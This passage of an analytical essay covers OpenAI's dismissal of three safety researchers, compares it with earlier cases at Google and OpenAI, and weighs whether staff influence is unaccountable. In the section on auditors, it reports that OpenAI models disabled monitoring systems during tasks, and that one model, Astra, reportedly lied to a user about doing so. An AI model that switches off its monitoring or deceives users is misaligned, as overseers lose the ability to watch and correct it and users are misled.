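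Wiblin finds the company's reasons weak, and thinks it suspicious that they differed for three people fired at the same time. However, a single leak investigation could find different violations by different people. OpenAI also had good reason to protect the designs of its models. When Anthropic announced in October that METR's staff would get access similar to its employees', it excluded model architectures from what staff should share, because of the risk of leaks. Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide things.

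Mowshowitz accepts that an employer may have legal and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished dissent, enforced a reasonable rule or made a mistake. Balesni later said part of him hoped it was a mistake, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

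### What their standing and contacts gained them

While the three were employed, their contacts gave them influence that most safety staff lack. METR and Redwood could publish findings that an OpenAI employee could not, and their August report revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak and Balesni had helped make the investigation behind that report possible.

Because of their reputation, they also got a quick answer after OpenAI dismissed them. They had asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk freely with outside experts. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed. The company could easily agree because Altman had already promised to admit evaluators on 12 September.

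Later in October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. So OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, which the three had feared it might do. The letter may have made ending the relationship more embarrassing, but OpenAI had been planning to expand outside access before the letter was written.

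Their reputation did not save their jobs. OpenAI accepted the bad publicity and the prospect of a "demand for transparency", which Casar promised to send, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. No colleagues are publicly known to have threatened to leave over the dismissals, and Mowshowitz noticed that people still at OpenAI were not commenting at all.

The secrecy of the case may help explain this silence. Everyone at OpenAI knew about Brockman's donation and could decide whether they objected, but few can have known what the three researchers had told outsiders. Someone who might have signed a petition for a colleague punished over safety would hesitate if that colleague might have leaked a valuable design. Others may have been afraid. Either way, OpenAI was much less likely to lose more staff over this case than over the donation.

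A concession to the researchers would also have set a much broader precedent than Brockman's decision, which concerned one executive's political donations. If OpenAI had kept the researchers after concluding that they broke its rules on secrets, it would have weakened those rules for everyone else.

Access to outside experts proved risky as well as useful. California's SB 53 does not protect reports to evaluators such as METR. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz considers this a key early test of whether the company wants such contacts to continue.

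METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening. If so, the dismissals have made the auditors' access less valuable, even though OpenAI kept its promise to admit them. OpenAI next disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. These cases show why candour with auditors matters and support the researchers' technical concern, but they are not evidence of why the researchers lost their jobs.

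### Earlier cases at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru emailed conditions for staying, which included learning who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google refused, she would work out a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also cited an email to colleagues that it considered inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her.

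Gebru had one of the strongest reputations in her field, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts her departure had raised among staff, and the company later revised how it reviews research, but it did not take her back. In February 2021 it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Platformer describes a common pattern in which executives lose enthusiasm for a team of this kind, some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation.

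Google had good reason to believe that Gebru would leave, so *p* was high in the bargaining model, but managers seem to have thought that *L* was small or that they would be better off without her. Because Gebru had set conditions for staying, Google could choose to have her leave and describe the departure as her own decision. An employee who asks for the same changes without mentioning a leaving date makes a weaker threat, but the employer can't respond by accepting a resignation.

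Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until April 2024, when the company fired him over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for a memo warning the board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI said his warnings to the board had not led to his dismissal.

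Aschenbrenner had access to directors, so people who outranked the executives heard his concern. This may also have made the executives angrier, as going over a manager's head often does. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it fired him for, and that this made the company look worse because outsiders could judge the reason. That gives employers an incentive to say less about why they fire someone.

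Ryan Beiermeister was a vice-president at OpenAI in charge of product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed her in January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation absolutely false. Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had questioned whether OpenAI could keep it away from children. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

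| | What they had pressed for | Employer's stated reason | Their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | Publishing a critical paper and learning who had reviewed it | Accepted her resignation and criticised an email to colleagues | Google fired her |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Better protection against spies | Leaking information | The document was harmless, and his memo to the board was the real reason |
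| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Stopping or changing "adult mode" | Sex discrimination | The accusation is false |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Models that people can monitor, and outside audits | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI punished safety advocacy or work with outsiders |

In every case the employer's stated reason was the employee's conduct rather than their opinions. One would expect such a reason from a company hiding retaliation, but also from one that tolerates dissent and fires people only for misconduct. A few well-publicised cases can't show how often critics at these companies lose their jobs.

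These cases show that access is easier to lose than reputation. Gebru, Aschenbrenner and the three researchers could still get the attention of journalists and other scientists after they left, but an employer can end someone's access in an afternoon. Influence that depends on access is therefore weakest when the employer most wants the critic to leave.

### The objection that staff influence is unaccountable

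Some officials dislike researchers' influence. According to Curi, policymakers complain that AI companies oppose a proposal and later support it. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If any agreement must also satisfy a small group of scientists, a government can't be sure the executives it negotiates with can deliver what they promise.

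The democratic objection to a staff veto over military contracts applies here too, since nobody elected the researchers. They are also unusually rich, often own shares in the company, and may be wrong about AI.

Nobody elected the executives either. Staff who objected to Brockman's donation were challenging a company president's decision to spend $25 million to influence elections, not interfering with a neutral process. In the disputes over state laws and pacing, employees were asking for elected governments to have more control over their employers, which is easier to defend than demanding that the company follow the employees' own judgement.

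Wiblin adds that events are moving too fast to rely on legislation alone. He argues that pressure from staff, journalists and campaigners has had remarkable results for the effort involved, partly because companies fear that employees will conclude they are working for the bad guys. On this view, staff pressure fills a gap until governments can act. But it may not always favour caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to defeat the directors who were meant to supervise the chief executive.

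The complaint about reliability is more persuasive when a company has already made a commitment. An official who has negotiated an agreement in good faith has a right to be annoyed if employees then force the company to withdraw. But executives could avoid much of this by consulting their researchers before they promise anything. Changing position on a bill before it passes is also a normal part of lobbying. Officials disagree on how serious the problem is. A White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner, and pointed out that it had just signed the President's voluntary safety agreement, which Brockman signed for the company.
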